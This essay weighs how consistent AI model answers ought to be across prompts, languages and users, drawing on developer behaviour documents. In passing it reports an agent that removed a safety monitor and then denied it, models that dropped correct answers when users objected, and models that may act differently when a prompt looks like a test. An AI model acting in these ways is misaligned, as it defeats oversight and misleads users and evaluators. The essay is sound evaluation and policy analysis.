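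Millgram points out that most everyday demands for consistency have exceptions that nobody can list in full. Someone with a plane ticket to Bologna and a train ticket on to Reggio Emilia should expect to arrive by evening, unless there is a strike, a forgotten passport, a closed airspace or some other problem. It is hard to hold people to a rule when they can always claim another exception. Similarly, a model could always cite some difference between two prompts to justify giving different answers, so people have to judge whether the reason is good enough.

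A model is fully coherent if there is one probability function P such that, in any conversation containing evidence E, the model's credence in any claim A is P(A | E). A tester can look for violations by asking related questions in separate chats, as Filbry and colleagues did.

No developer could verify that everything a model might assert is fully coherent. Even 300 yes-or-no claims have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible combinations of true and false. Hofweber and colleagues note, in discussing training text, that no known method of checking a large set of statements for consistency is fast in every case. Requiring full coherence would also make developers repair conflicts that never affect anyone, an effort that a fragmented mind sensibly avoids.

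### Reasons to ask for more

Users need answers that don't depend on how strongly they object. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers disputed correct climate answers from 15 models. All 15 abandoned a significant share of these answers, mostly at the first objection. The report doesn't give results by model, so users can't tell from it how their own chatbot behaves. Illingworth ran a similar test on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations, and one of the three gave way.

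Evaluators need consistency too, because they can test a model in only a tiny fraction of the situations it will encounter. If a model acts differently when a prompt looks like a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, addresses one form of this problem. A passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task shows signs of being an evaluation.

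Accusing a model of lying also assumes that it has a stable belief. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent it was running had removed a safety monitor and later denied it. The denial was a lie only if the agent still believed it had removed the monitor. If the agent's beliefs changed with each prompt, tests like MASK would have no stable belief to compare its statements with.

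The sure-loss argument adds little to these reasons, since few users will make bets with a chatbot in two contexts. The argument matters more for a company that lets agents buy and sell on its behalf.

### Reasons to ask for less

Conflicting answers can reveal mistakes. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions in three languages, is right 80 per cent of the time in each, and makes its errors independently. All three answers agree on 0.8³ + 0.2³, or 52 per cent, of the questions, and the majority answer is right about 90 per cent of the time. If training made the model repeat the same errors in every language, it would still be wrong on 20 per cent of the questions, but nobody could find those errors by comparing languages. Real errors overlap, so comparison helps less than this example suggests. Still, a developer should use the disagreements to find mistakes before training the model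 to answer consistently.

A strong consistency requirement can also remove useful adaptation, such as explaining warfarin differently to a child and a cardiologist. This is more an objection to requiring the same words than to requiring the same facts, but a developer's training may not separate the two.

The objection about imposing one outlook is strongest for values. A model that gave everyone the same view of euthanasia could influence opinion in many countries that reached different views through their own debates. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI raises the related worry that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society. But a model that supports the local majority everywhere isn't neutral either, and it would do little for people in the minority. Giving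 the same balanced account of the arguments in every language avoids both problems, though someone still has to decide which arguments to include.

### What two developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both admit that their models don't always comply. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks for a constant character more than for constant answers. Claude may change its tone or adopt a persona, but its underlying values should stay the same, as an actor's do from one part to the next. The honesty rules cover only sincere assertions, so role-play that a user has set up doesn't count as lying. Claude should also behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

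Anthropic uses "good values" to mean real care and the practical wisdom to apply it, not a fixed set of correct values. Two different answers can therefore express the same values. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also cares about Claude's psychological security and sense of self but is unsure whether Claude is conscious.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz still finds the Spec more rule-based than the constitution. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about. Constantin reports that the model shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear, and that it may take a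 side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

The new Spec's section on context also comes close to requiring the model to explain differences between its answers. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model shouldn't use a memory or an earlier chat merely because it is available. It should distinguish what users have said from what it has inferred about them, and answer questions about its use of context fully and accurately. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation.

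An earlier version, published by OpenAI (2025), included a standard close to invariance, which was that the facts in an answer to an objective question should not vary with how the user phrases the question.

These provisions leave some hard cases open. If a Greek user and a Turkish user each ask the model to take a side on the Aegean islands, it is allowed to, but the provisions don't specify whether it must take the same side with both. The rule against telling people what they want to hear suggests that it must. Keeping the model's values constant also doesn't determine how far its estimates may differ between contexts. A model could be equally honest and careful in English and Yoruba, yet put the chance of a drug interaction at 30 per cent in one and 60 per cent in the other.

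### Matching the requirement to the answer

The consistency required should depend on the kind of answer. For facts, probabilities and warnings of danger, a developer should require correct answers where there is an answer key. Elsewhere, the developer should require answers to stay the same under irrelevant changes, such as changes in wording or language that preserve the question's meaning. There is a serious risk that the model will give the same wrong answer in every context, so the developer should check accuracy separately in each language before and after any consistency training.

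Answers to questions about law, custom and personal advice can differ between contexts if the model explains why, since the right answer depends on circumstances that users often leave out. On contested moral and political questions, the model should give everyone the same account of the dispute. If it takes a side, it should take the same side with everyone who offers the same arguments.

Full coherence is worth requiring only for small groups of claims that people use together, such as a drug's doses, interactions and warnings. A developer can ask the model about each claim in a separate conversation and check whether the answers could all be true together. For twenty yes-or-no claims, a computer can go through the roughly one million combinations of true and false in seconds.
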